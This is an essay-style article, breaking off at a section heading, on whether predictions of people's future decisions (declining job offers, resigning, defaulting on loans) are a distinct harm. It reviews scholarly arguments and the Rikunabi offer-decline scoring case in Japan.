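# Predictions about people's future choices as a distinct category of harm

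## What a prediction about a choice is

Employers, lenders, universities and insurers use personal data to estimate what particular people will do, including what they will decide. A *choice prediction* is an estimate that an identified person will make a certain decision they have not yet made. For example, a company may estimate whether a student will turn down its job offer, whether an employee who has given no notice will resign within the year, or whether a borrower who has paid every instalment will stop paying. Scholars disagree about whether choice predictions do people a kind of harm that ordinary rules on personal data miss, and the disagreement depends partly on how organisations make and use them.

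### Settled and unsettled facts

The student gave the company some of what it knows about her, such as her name, her degree subject and the date she applied. Other items are *inferences*, statements about a person that someone works out from data about them or about people like them. Many inferences concern *settled facts*, which are already true or false when the inference is made. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2023) gives the example of a US supermarket chain that in 2011 used loyalty-card purchases to infer which customers were pregnant. Each customer was either pregnant or not, whatever the chain concluded. Whether the student will decline her offer next month is an *unsettled fact*, so the company cannot yet be right or wrong about it.

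The legal scholar Hideyuki Matsumi calls settled information "vested". The distinction matters because data protection laws often let people correct false information about themselves. A customer whom the chain wrongly marks as pregnant can prove the error, but the student cannot prove in March that she will accept in April. Saying that she intends to accept only adds evidence. If the company put the chance of refusal at 70%, even her acceptance would not prove the estimate wrong, since three in ten such students should accept. In *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and Daniel Solove (2025) class predictions as inferences that need separate legal treatment, and the difficulty of proving one false is among the four problems they identify.

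The boundary can be hard to draw in practice. Suppose the employee is already secretly applying for other jobs. The conclusion that he is looking for work concerns a settled fact, but whether he will have resigned by December is still open, because he could change his mind or fail to find anything. An employer who sees his updated online CV may move from the first conclusion to predicting his resignation without noticing. *Profiling* covers both. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, which is close to the definition in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

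### From records to a score

A conventional choice prediction starts with data about other people. The company gathers records of students who received offers in earlier years, including what each of them did. An analyst fits a statistical model that links the recorded traits to the outcome, then enters the new student's data and obtains a *score*, a number that ranks people by how likely the predictor thinks an outcome is. The score need not be a probability; it can be a rating from one to five. Somebody then picks a cut-off, and the company treats students who score above it as likely to decline. Finally, somebody acts on the prediction. For example, a recruiter telephones the student or gives her place to another candidate.

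*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) studies a related category, systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. In its college admissions examples, a model that forecasts each applicant's first-year grades belongs to this category. A program that imitates admissions officers' past decisions does not, because it doesn't forecast an event, and neither does a program that ranks whole high schools, because it doesn't make decisions about individuals. Choice prediction is narrower because the outcome must be the person's own decision, but broader because the predictor need not use machine learning and nobody has to act on the result.

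Suppose 200 earlier students shared this student's subject, home region and number of applications, and 60 of them declined. The simplest model gives her a score of 0.30, though she may never have declined a job offer. Her own data only places her in that group, and the 30% is that group's rate. Commercial models weigh many more traits, and a bank usually has the borrower's own payment history, which is informative. But other borrowers' records still determine how much a late payment counts against her. Solove, in an essay for TeachPrivacy, criticizes sentencing scores in criminal courts for relying on "past data involving other people, not the defendant".

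Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about a population to a statement about one person the "prediction gap", and he describes crossing it as placing a bet. The 30% figure describes 200 past students. To apply it to the next student, the company must assume that those students are the right comparison, though she also belongs to other groups, such as people who visited the office or people with a partner in another city, whose rates may differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Mühlhoff adds that withholding information gives a person little protection. For example, Facebook can use data from users who state their sexual orientation to estimate it for users who never did.

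A manager can also describe a colleague to a chatbot built on a large language model and ask whether the colleague will quit, without using a table of past cases. Or the predictor can build a *digital twin*, a language model set up with data about one real person to answer as that person would. These methods may involve no score, no cut-off and no record of how often similar answers turned out right. The predictions still draw on other people's behaviour, through the model's training text.

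Judging a score requires three more terms. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome happens. *Precision* is the share of flagged people for whom the predicted outcome would happen. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) gives the usual formula, P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, which means that of all the people who receive score r, a proportion r has the outcome.

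A prediction's precision, meaning the share of flagged people who do what was predicted, depends on the base rate, which varies widely. Antoniou, Lyman and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Borrowing in the Credit Card Market*, began with 2.19 million British cardholders, of whom 0.95% defaulted over two years. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* reports a default rate of 19% over 26 months for a Mexican card popular with first-time borrowers. Among 10,000 of the British cardholders, a score that flags 60% of future defaulters and 20% of everyone else would flag 57 of the 95 defaulters and 1,981 people who would have paid, a precision of just under 3%. Among the Mexican cardholders, the same score would have a precision of 41%. To be right half the time in the British group, a score would have to flag defaulters at about 104 times the rate of other people.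 Rescaling a score does not help, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows for criminal risk scores, because if people stay in the same order, the options for whom to flag stay the same.

A score can be well calibrated without distinguishing between people. A bank that gave every one of the British cardholders a score of 0.95% would be perfectly calibrated but would learn nothing about any of them. A score can also rank people well but state the wrong probabilities. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) describes models that ranked users by their likelihood of going on to seek help but consistently overstated that likelihood. Whether a user counted as "likely" to seek help depended heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose. At 50%, the main model predicted that almost nobody would seek help within a year. At 6%, the actual one-year rate, it identified most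 of those who did, along with many who did not.

### Declining, quitting and defaulting

Declining an offer is wholly the person's decision. The student may have pressing reasons to decline, such as a sick parent or a better salary elsewhere, but the offer stands until she refuses it.

Quitting is mostly the employee's decision, and official US statistics count it separately from layoffs and discharges. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) gives 3.4 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges out of 5.3 million separations for September 2026. Some of those who quit were ill, followed a partner to another city, or had a manager who made staying unbearable. If the employer ends the job first, nobody finds out whether a prediction that the employee would quit was right. More than a third of that month's separations were not quits, so an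 employer that trains a model on everyone who left will get a score for departure for any reason, rather than for resignation.

Mortgage borrowers may default because they can't pay, because they don't want to, or both, and economists have argued for decades about the proportions. In a *strategic* default, a homeowner who owes more than the house is worth stops paying although she could continue. In a *cash-flow* default, she can't pay because of a life event such as a lost job, an illness or a divorce. A *double-trigger* default requires both a life event and a house worth less than the loan. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million US borrowers. They reasoned that people whose homes are worth more than their loans have no strategic motive, so the drop in their income before default can serve as a benchmark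 for defaults caused by life events. Income fell almost identically among defaulters who owed more than their homes were worth. Ganong and Noel concluded that 6% of this second group's defaults were purely strategic, 70% came from life events alone and 24% required both. Earlier estimates of the strategic share ranged from 30% to 70%.

Low (2022), in *What Triggers Mortgage Default?*, reached much the same conclusion from a survey matched to national mortgage records. Nearly all defaulters reported a shock that left them short of money, and roughly a third of defaults followed shocks other than a loss of income, such as an unexpected expense. Defaulters have some reason to invent a misfortune, but the other study used bank records, which don't depend on what borrowers report.

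Willingness to repay still plays some part in default. Antoniou and colleagues compared cards that belonged to the same person and fell behind in the same month, some of which the lender later wrote off. They found no evidence that people ran up debt on cards they were about to abandon. But they also describe an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues in which cardholders defaulted less often after a message calling it an injustice not to repay when able. Such a message could hardly work on people with no money at all. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026) studies commercial property, where the theoretical case for strategic default is strongest, so the proportions for household mortgages may not carry over to other loans.

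A lender's files seldom show why a particular borrower defaulted. Ganong and Noel point out that mortgage-servicing data don't include current income or the life events that might have triggered a default. A model trained on such files predicts missed payments, whatever their cause.

This affects what one can sensibly call a harm of predicted choice. If the wrong lies in treating a person's decision as though they had already made it, the complaint fits the student completely and the employee fairly well. It fits the borrower only in part, because much of what a default score forecasts is bad luck. She may have good grounds to object to losing credit over that, but they concern fairness, error or discrimination, not the pre-empting of her will. Describing every default as a choice would also blame people who lost their jobs. Some commercial products predict choices and misfortunes together.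 One life insurance tool that Wang and colleagues examined predicts "mortality or policy lapse", which groups dying with ceasing to pay the premium.

### Three parties and a question in two parts

A *predictor* makes a choice prediction about the *person predicted*, and a *recipient* uses it. When the Japanese job site Rikunabi sold employers scores for how likely students were to decline job offers, the site was the predictor and the employers were the recipients. A bank that scores its own customers is both predictor and recipient. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) stress that these positions are unequal in institutions, where staff have the power to act on a system's output, while the people it concerns "can only respond, appeal, or contest".

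The recipient's response to a prediction can matter more than the prediction's quality. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which suggested that the system had little or no effect. A manager who sees an employee's high resignation score might offer him a raise, or she might stop spending money on his training, and he might leave because of it. That would be a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that makes its outcome more likely because people act on it.

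A prediction may harm a person as soon as it is made, or only when someone acts on it. An employer might compute a resignation score for every employee and delete the file unread. If harm requires action, the employees were not harmed, though they ran a risk that someone would open the file. Under Mühlhoff's definition, a predictor violates someone's privacy by predicting personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be accurate, and nobody need have used it. Whether computing the unread scores violates the employees' privacy under this definition depends on how broadly one reads "could".

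The person may also learn of the prediction. People who learn what an AI system expects of them may match their choices to it, even when this leaves them worse off, according to *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026). The prediction then changes the outcome although no employer or bank has acted on it. A law that regulates only hiring and lending decisions would not cover this effect or the unread file.

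## Arguments for and against treating these predictions as a separate harm

In *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and Solove argue that four problems justify treating predictions separately in law. They also worry more broadly that, as more decisions are based on predictions, the organisations that run predictive systems gain power over what happens, and the people the predictions are about lose some of their ability to "author their own future".

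Matsumi and Solove's category is wider than choice prediction, since it also includes events such as accidents. Anyone who argues that choice predictions cause a separate harm must therefore justify two distinctions, one between the future and the present and another between decisions and other future events. Matsumi and Solove's four problems mostly support the first distinction. The second needs further arguments about agency and bargaining.

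### Four problems with predictions

Matsumi and Solove use *fossilization* to describe the way predictions reinforce patterns in past data, including past bias. Suppose the company that is recruiting the student paid no moving costs until last year, and students from distant regions often turned down its offers. A model fitted to those years predicts that anyone from a distant region is likely to refuse. If recruiters then favour local students, the company makes few distant offers and gathers little evidence of whether its new moving allowance has changed anything. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has called this risk "scaling the past while freezing the future". Lenders have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the lender Upstart has default data only on people who received loans, so its data never show which applicants it wrongly refused.

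Inferences about settled facts also come from old data, though. The supermarket's pregnancy model would become less accurate if shopping habits changed. Any system that learns from past records can perpetuate outdated patterns, but the problem is especially bad for predictions about future choices, because acting on them can prevent the evidence that would correct them from arising.

The student cannot falsify her 70% refusal score, since even accepting the offer would not refute it. The company can test its scores in bulk by collecting everyone who scored about 70% and counting how many declined. A right to correct one's own data does little to help her, because only the company has the records needed to find errors. Hildebrandt notes that information need not be true to count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a prediction can fall under the Regulation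 even if the person it concerns cannot prove it wrong.

Judgments about the present can also have this problem. No later event will test a manager's note that an employee "lacks commitment", whereas a two-year default prediction can be checked after two years. But the recipient of a prediction usually acts before that date and can then issue another. An employee who was expected to resign this year and is still in his job in December may start January with a new score. According to Hildebrandt's review, Matsumi and Solove suggest that predictions should expire, which would at least stop an expired one from following him to his next employer.

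The 2023 draft of the article illustrates *preemptive intervention* with a bus driver. An algorithm predicts that the driver will have an accident, the company sends the driver for training, and no accident follows. The company may conclude that the training worked, while the driver may conclude that the prediction was wrong and the training a waste of time. Both conclusions fit the record equally well, because nobody can observe what the driver would have done without the training.

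The company could learn something about its drivers as a group. Suppose it flags 200 of them, randomly picks 100 for training, and over the next year counts 20 accidents among the untrained drivers and 12 among the trained. It then has reason to think that flagged drivers have accidents at a rate of about 20% without training, and that training prevented about eight accidents. But 88 trained drivers had no accident, and about 80 of them would have been safe anyway. None of the 88 can find out whether the training kept her from having an accident. Few companies would run this test, since it means leaving drivers they believe to be dangerous on the road without training.

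Interventions also distort the records that the next model learns from. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital, because hospitals tended to place them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a bus company gave its risky drivers training and then refitted its model, the model could rate them as safe for the same reason. If the company dismisses a driver instead, its prediction that the driver would have an accident on its buses can never be tested. Likewise, if the recruiter gives away a student's place because she is predicted to decline it, nobody can find out whether she would have accepted.

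A doctor who immediately treats a suspected infection may likewise never learn whether the patient had it, but could have taken a sample first. The bus company had nothing to examine, because the accident had not happened. This is a real difference between settled and unsettled facts, and I think it supports Matsumi and Solove's case more than two of the four problems, fossilization and unfalsifiability, do.

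Predictions about future choices differ most clearly from inferences about existing facts when they are *self-fulfilling*. Inferring that a customer is pregnant does not affect whether she is, but predicting that a borrower will default can help cause the default. Wang and colleagues note that the premium a lender sets using a predictive model can itself make repayment less likely. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that such predictions are troublesome partly because true predictions are hard to fault. A lender who sees a high risk score followed by a default counts the prediction as a success, even if the premium contributed to the default. Still, the effect depends on how recipients of a prediction respond, and an employer who expects a resignation may prevent it by offering a raise. Experiments are needed to show how often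 and how strongly predictions fulfil themselves.

Hildebrandt thinks scholars had already made most of these points, but she values the article because Matsumi and Solove do not reduce everything to harm. In her view, cost-benefit reasoning can deal with a risk to someone's rights only by first turning it into a risk of harm, which leaves out the effect of predictions on human agency. If she is right, "a separate harm" is too narrow a description. An employee whose manager quietly stops considering him for projects, for example, may never be able to show a loss. But a court needs a loss to award compensation, and Hildebrandt instead proposes legislation that creates countervailing powers and reaches beyond data protection law.

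None of the four problems depends on the outcome being a decision. The bus driver does not choose to crash.

### Respect for the person deciding

The legal scholar Barbara Underwood raised the objection that a selector who turns someone away because of her predicted conduct treats that conduct as fixed, although she remains free to act otherwise. Underwood's article, *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), is about selecting people for benefits such as parole and credit by predicting their behaviour. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) makes a related complaint in an essay for *The Economist* that forecasting people as one forecasts the weather treats them as inert objects. In a 2021 essay, *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, she argued that part of being human is being able to defy the odds. Pennington (2022) quotes her warning from that essay that the more we use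 AI to predict people's futures and treat them accordingly, "the more we narrow human agency".

In the student's case, the argument is that she has not yet decided, and some of the reasons she will act on don't exist yet, such as the impression her future manager makes on her next week. If the company gives her place away because of a score, it replaces her decision with those of earlier students. On this view, that wrongs her even if she would have declined, because the decision was hers to make.

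Critics can fairly ask what a student loses when she is denied an offer she would have declined anyway. One answer is that an election official who fills in a voter's ballot exactly as the voter would have done still wrongs the voter. But the student, unlike the voter, had no right to the choice she was denied. The argument is therefore stronger when the person already has the choice. Withdrawing a student's offer because she will probably refuse it takes something from her. Not making the offer is harder to object to on this ground, though she may have other complaints, such as discrimination.

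In *Prophecy* (2026), Véliz bases part of her case on the claim that "Facts belong to the present and the past". Martin Cohen objects in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. Neither example involves anybody's decision, so the objection does not apply to predictions about choices. In *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (2024), Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni trace the dispute to Aristotle, who held that a sea battle must either happen tomorrow or not, although neither outcome is necessary today. On the modern view they describe, the future does not yet exist, and people's decisions will produce it. The argument from respect does not depend on settling this dispute, because even if there is already a fact about what the student will do in April,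 nobody can check it in March.

Another argument for the same conclusion rests on due process. Kerr and Earle, in *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption*, treat the presumption of innocence as one case of a wider moral principle that limits what institutions may assume about people without evidence tested in their presence. With a no-fly list, they write, "Prediction simply replaces the need for proof". Solove, in his essay for TeachPrivacy, sees the same problem in the film *Minority Report*, where seers foretell a killing but miss what the two men involved are thinking, including that one has changed his mind about committing murder. A resignation score likewise predicts an act but contains nothing about the employee's reasons.

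One objection to treating these predictions as a separate harm is that people predict one another's decisions all the time. A friend who orders for you because she knows what you will have isn't insulting you, and a host who expects six of ten guests to come buys food for six. Ordinary cooperation would be impossible without such predictions. Managers also predicted resignations long before they had software, often from prejudice. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that the faults of human judgment don't justify handing decisions about people to machines, because those decisions involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms handle badly. That is a good reason to distrust automation, but it doesn't show that prediction itself is disrespectful.

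The response to a prediction matters more here than the prediction itself. A company that expects a student to refuse its offer may keep a second candidate in reserve, or phone her to ask what would help her accept. She can still accept in both cases, but not if the company withdraws the offer. The argument from respect is therefore only an objection to taking a decision away from someone because one thinks one knows what they will choose.

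A rule against predicting people's choices could also be evaded by rewording. An employer told not to predict resignations can record that an employee "is unhappy now", or that he resembles past employees who left. The first statement is a different claim with a different use, since it may be true of someone who will stay for 20 years, and the employee can dispute it. The second is the same prediction in the present tense, since the employer has no other reason to care about the resemblance. A rule could therefore consider what the recipient uses a statement to estimate. But its scope would then depend on the employer's purpose, which the employee is badly placed to prove, and it would lose much of the clarity expected of a rule about the future.

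### Acting before the decision

Someone who knows that you are wavering can act before you make up your mind. Kerr and Earle come close to this argument when they classify predictions by purpose. *Consequential* predictions help a person foresee the results of her actions, as a lawyer's advice does. *Preferential* predictions are guesses about what she will like, made in order to sell it to her. *Preemptive* predictions serve somebody else, typically a state or a company, and are used to reduce her options.

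In bargaining, predictions can close off a person's options without any such intention. Suppose a company can offer a $3,000 signing bonus, which raises the chance of acceptance from 90% to 95% for an eager student and from 40% to 60% for a wavering one. The company pays only those who accept, so the expected cost is $2,850 for the eager student and $1,800 for the wavering one. Each extra acceptance therefore costs $57,000 among eager students and $9,000 among wavering ones. A company with good predictions will offer the bonus only to wavering students, so the eager student loses out because she is predictable. Without the predictions, the company could not have told her apart from the others, and she might have got the bonus.

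The argument does not show that prediction harms everyone. The waverer gains, and so does an employee who gets a raise because his employer fears losing him. But the person predicted loses control over when the other side learns how she is leaning. That control is valuable in any negotiation, which is why people hide their enthusiasm for a house they want to buy.

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, extend the worry to a whole market. Online advertising has long sold people's attention, and they warn that companies could use conversational AI to draw out people's plans, forecast them, steer them and sell access to them. Someone who tells an assistant that she is tired of her job reveals more than a shopping record would, and she does so before deciding anything. An employer, a recruiter or a short-term lender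 might each pay to reach her at that point. The article warns about where commercial incentives lead, but it does not measure an existing trade in predictions of resignations or job refusals.

One objection to these arguments is that every negotiator guesses at the other side's intentions, including the student when she asks former interns how badly the company needs people. Leverage also doesn't require a prediction. An employer who learns that an employee's visa ties him to the job has a fact that is at least as useful as a prediction. The unfairness then seems to come from secrecy and from one side having far more information. But the objection doesn't address timing, which is the strongest argument for treating decisions separately from other events. An offer, a threat or a well-placed message can change a decision that hasn't been made yet, but not last year's decision or the weather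 on the day of a bus accident.

### Other people's data

Mühlhoff argues that the wrong lies in using many people's data to estimate something about one person. He describes three kinds of threat to privacy, each of which dominated public debate at a different time. From the 1960s people feared intrusion, such as the theft of confidential records. From the 1990s they feared re-identification. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data that the state had released without names. Prediction, the main threat since about 2010, involves neither theft nor re-identification, because a company can train its model on anonymous records.

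Consent is a poor safeguard against these predictions. When a user lets a platform link her "likes" to her health, she is in effect also deciding for other people, whose health the platform can then estimate. Mühlhoff concludes that privacy against prediction has to be a collective good. He defines a violation against an individual, but he also defines protection for the whole community "against the predictive capacities of large data processors". He wants that protection to apply before anyone uses a model, and he thinks groups should be able to exercise rights that the law now gives to individuals.

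On this account, a prediction's accuracy does not excuse it. A lender that uses an accurate default model to charge a borrower more treats her unequally on the basis of predicted information, just as it would with a bad model. This position is demanding because lenders have to decide whom to trust with money, and a bank that could not use other borrowers' records would have to rely on collateral or personal acquaintance, or charge everybody the same. But Mühlhoff's definition covers only predictions made without a person's knowledge or against her will. It may not cover a borrower who asks for a loan knowing the bank will score her, though her agreement means little if every bank does the same.

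Mühlhoff also concedes that the threat to the individual is old. Bank advisers judged creditworthiness by stereotypes before computers did. In his view, the change is that a few companies can now make such estimates about almost anyone, automatically and at very little extra cost. That is a strong argument about scale and power, but it applies to estimates of a person's present sexual orientation as much as to predictions of her next career move. It supports rules for estimates drawn from other people's data, but gives no reason to single out estimates about the future or about decisions.

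### Use, secrecy and power

The harm may lie in how predictions are used rather than in the predictions themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems but, once in use, work as interventions in people's lives. On this view, the student's complaint is about the lost offer, and the employee's is about the training he didn't get. Véliz herself often writes more about power than about knowledge. Her Oxford college, Hertford, summarizes *Prophecy* as contending that the main promise of prediction is "domination over others".

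Wang and colleagues offer the most developed version of a case against use. They collected 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of the category they call *predictive optimization*, and studied eight in detail, including Upstart's lending model and a tool for predicting which students will drop out. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by those standards. They list seven flaws:

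- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- developers measure a stand-in for what they care about;
- the people in the training data differ from the people the system is used on;
- social outcomes are hard to predict;
- performance differs between groups in ways that technical fixes don't cure;
- proper appeals would use up the savings from automation;
- people change their behaviour to get better scores.

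*Against Predictive Optimization* reports concrete or partial evidence of every flaw it describes in each of the eight systems it examines. Some of the partial evidence comes from closely related systems or from the researchers' own reasoning, because the companies publish so little. The 2023 draft calls predictive optimization as a whole "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it.

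"Against Predictive Optimization" gives an example in which a student has a high dropout score because he plans to move to another city, so extra tutoring will not keep him. An accurate prediction of a choice can thus be useless to a recipient who doesn't know the reason for it. However, the flaws the paper describes apply equally to predictions of illness, and one of the eight systems it examines predicts healthcare costs. Its category therefore includes events that nobody chooses.

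Wang and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that predicting people's decisions is always a serious wrong. A travel agency uses machine learning to predict who may soon decide to take a holiday and sends those people advertisements. The agency does this for profit, and quite possibly in secret, but Wang and colleagues consider it less objectionable than the systems in their study because the consequences are minor. They would judge each use by how severe the consequences are, how much choice the person has between decision makers, whether a public body is involved, and whether the system provides an opportunity or imposes a burden. These criteria explain most of the difference between the travel agency's prediction and a pretrial detention score. Anyone who argues that predicting a choice is wrong in itself has to explain why the travel agency's prediction seems to matter so little.

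Accuracy also affects the arguments about use and bargaining differently. Better scores would partly address the complaint that employers act on unreliable predictions, but they would worsen the bargaining problem by showing employers more reliably who is wavering. A regulator that required only accuracy would therefore reduce wrongful flags while leaving employees exposed when the system correctly identifies them as wavering.

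### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed an alternative to a separate category for predictions. They criticise EU law for treating inferences as, in a phrase Mühlhoff quotes, "economy class" personal data, over which people have weaker rights than over data they supplied. Under their proposal, an organisation that wants to draw a high-risk inference would first have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable. High-risk inferences include those that damage privacy or reputation, and those that are used for important decisions but are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions.

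This would cover the student, the employee and the borrower without a law that distinguishes the future from the present. It would also cover the manager's note about commitment, which a law on predictions would miss, and there would be little to gain from rewording a prediction to avoid the law. It works fairly well for claims that can't be proven false, because the student would not have to prove that she will accept. She could instead object that a 30% refusal rate among 200 past students is a poor basis for judging her.

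Mühlhoff thinks the right is too weak, since even a reasonable inference can support unequal treatment that he considers wrong. The problems Matsumi and Solove describe suggest a narrower gap. A company might show that its accident predictions are reliable without knowing whether training the drivers it flags helps. A lender might show that borrowers with high risk scores do default, even though its own interest rates are part of the reason. On the argument from respect, closing off a person's decision is objectionable even when the evidence is good. Lawmakers could cover much of this by requiring organizations to justify their responses as well as their inferences. The remaining case for a separate category would then mainly be that undecided people deserve some protection from others who would act before they decide.

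### The arguments applied to the three decisions

Predicting that a student will decline a job offer is the strongest case for a separate harm. The outcome is wholly her decision, so the argument from respect applies with full force once she has the offer. The bargaining argument also applies, because the bonus example is about her. Preemptive intervention is severe if the company never makes the offer, because nothing can then show that she would have accepted. The rewording objection has some force, since she may already prefer a rival, but a preference in March is weak evidence about a choice that depends on the next month's offers. The prediction could also be self-fulfilling, for example if recruiters put less effort into students they expect to lose, though this matters less here than in a job that lasts for years.

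The arguments rank differently for predictions that an employee will quit. Those from bargaining and self-fulfilment are the strongest, because employer and employee deal with each other every day, so a resignation score can affect the employee's pay, training and projects in many ways, and he has many chances to react. The argument from respect applies to a manager who gives up on him, but hardly to one who asks whether he is happy. The objection that a prediction can be reworded as a claim about the present is stronger here than in the other cases, because much of what an employer could use, such as an updated online CV, really is about the present. Employers also have an ordinary interest in planning for vacancies, and an anonymous estimate for a whole department would serve much of that interest without predicting any one person's choice.

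The argument from respect applies least well to predictions of default, because life events played a part in nearly all the mortgage defaults that Ganong and Noel analysed. Most borrowers who default are not exercising a freedom that the lender should have left open. The bargaining argument applies in a few cases. A homeowner who owes more than her house is worth, but can still pay, might ask the lender to reduce her debt, and a lender that predicts she will keep paying has less reason to agree. The problems about the future apply much better. A refused applicant cannot show that she would have repaid, a higher interest rate can help to cause the default it was meant to cover, and a lender that learns only from the loans it granted can repeat an old mistake indefinitely. Borrowers thus have a good case for protection against predictions, but bus drivers have the same case.

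How accurate these predictions are and what happens to people because of them are empirical questions, and several of the positions above depend on the answers. If resignation scores barely improve on the base rate, employers gain little leverage from them, and the employee's main grievance is that his manager acts on noise. If the scores are good, the eager student and the loyal employee have more to fear than the people the system misjudges. Testing whether predictions cause their own fulfilment requires comparing people whom a recipient treated according to a prediction with similar people whom it did not. Even the argument from respect, which does not depend on accuracy, would matter less in practice if recipients mostly ignored the scores.

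## The Rikunabi case and Japan's legal response

Between March 2018 and July 2019, the Japanese recruitment company Recruit Career sold employers scores for how likely particular students were to turn them down. The service closely matched the example of the student and her job offer, and Japanese regulators had to decide what was unlawful about it. After they intervened, Recruit Career had to explain the service in some detail.

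### Why employers feared declined offers

Japanese students who graduate in the same year all look for jobs at the same time. *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting* (Kudo, Arai and Ema, 2020) explains that a student may collect informal offers from several companies and then decline all but one. By then most other candidates have offers, so the companies she turns down struggle to replace her. A shortage of workers made this worse. Among university students who graduated in March 2019, 97.6% found work, the second-highest rate since the government's survey began in 1997.

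Recruit Career ran Rikunabi, one of Japan's largest job sites, and opened a new version for each graduating class. The version for 2020 graduates listed 31,564 companies and had about 820,000 student members. Kudo and colleagues quote a personnel manager who told the press it would be useful to know which students had a 50% chance of declining and which had a 5% chance. The manager said that if two students were equally good, it was efficient to concentrate on the one with the 5% chance.

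A company that only wants to fill its posts doesn't need individual scores. If students usually decline half of its offers and it wants 50 recruits, it can make 100 offers, and if students decide independently it will usually get between 40 and 60 acceptances. It needs only last year's refusal rate to work this out. Individual scores become useful when the company wants to treat students differently, for example by favouring those likely to accept, as the manager suggested, or by spending more time on those who are undecided.

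Some employers also put pressure on students who might decline. *オワハラに該当しうる例* (2023), a sheet from a government liaison council, lists examples of conduct that can interfere with students' freedom to choose a job, including making an offer conditional on the student giving up other applications, forcing her to sign an acceptance early, and calling her to repeated meetings after she has said she wants to decline. The sheet doesn't mention predictions, but a recruiter could use a score of how likely each student is to decline to choose whom to pressure.

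### From browsing records to stars

Recruit Career launched "Rikunabi DMP Follow" (DMP is short for data management platform) as a trial product on 1 March 2018. Each client paid about 4 to 5 million yen a year, according to *リクナビ事案の概要と教育分野への示唆*, a summary of the case by the education researcher Toshiyuki Takeda. Recruit Career's *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding “Rikunabi DMP Follow”* (2019) describes two versions of the service.

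Until February 2019, the employer sent Recruit Career its own ID number for each applicant instead of a name, together with information from cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser so that they can recognise it later. Recruit Career used the cookie information to find the same browser's activity on Rikunabi, calculated a score, and returned it with the ID number. Recruit Career could therefore maintain that it handled nothing that identified anyone, even though the employer then used the ID number to match the score to a student's name.

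From March 2019 the employer sent the applicants' names, and Recruit Career matched them directly with its Rikunabi records. Because the company now knew whom it was scoring, it decided it needed the students' consent.

The prediction method was broadly the same. Recruit Career built a separate model for each client by comparing the Rikunabi activity of the previous year's applicants who had accepted with that of those who had declined or withdrawn. It then applied the model to current applicants. For instance, if last year's decliners had kept browsing rival employers' pages late in the season, a current applicant who did the same might get a higher score. Recruit Career has not published the models, so outsiders don't know which signals mattered. Kudo and colleagues think the service was probably less sophisticated than machine learning, although some news outlets wrote that artificial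 intelligence made the predictions.

The scores ran from 0.0 to 1.0, with a blank or "N/A" where Recruit Career could not calculate one. The company converted them into one to five stars, or into other symbols if the client preferred. In its sample report, a score of 0.1 earned one star, 0.23 and 0.4 earned two, and 0.53 and 0.61 earned three. Recruit Career stresses that the score was not a percentage, so 0.4 did not mean a 40% chance of declining. But in the same document it describes the score as "representing the probability" that the applicant would withdraw, and the stars in the sample appear under a heading about the likelihood of declining. A recruiter could easily have read 0.61 as a 61% chance. At best the scores ranked students by how likely they were to decline, and even the ranking may have been poor, since Recruit Career gives no figure for precision or calibration.

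Recruit Career calculated scores for 74,878 people, 12,330 from the 2019 graduating class and 62,548 from the 2020 class. It had contracts with 38 companies and delivered scores to 34 of them. That is an average of at least 2,200 people per client, far more than most companies hire in two years, so many of those scored were probably applicants with no offer yet. This fits the score's definition, which covered withdrawing during selection as well as declining an offer.

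Clients had to agree not to use the scores to select applicants, and Recruit Career says its sales staff checked how clients used them. Among the clients that made public statements, thirteen said they used the scores to follow up with applicants and candidates. The Daiwa Institute of Research group said it was testing technology for later use, and Mitsubishi Electric said it was analysing the behaviour of people who declined. These statements may all be true, but the ban on using the scores for selection was hard to enforce. A recruiter who has seen four stars beside a name can't easily forget them when choosing between two similar candidates. Following up also treats people differently, since somebody decides who gets a phone call and what the caller says.

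### The students who had not agreed

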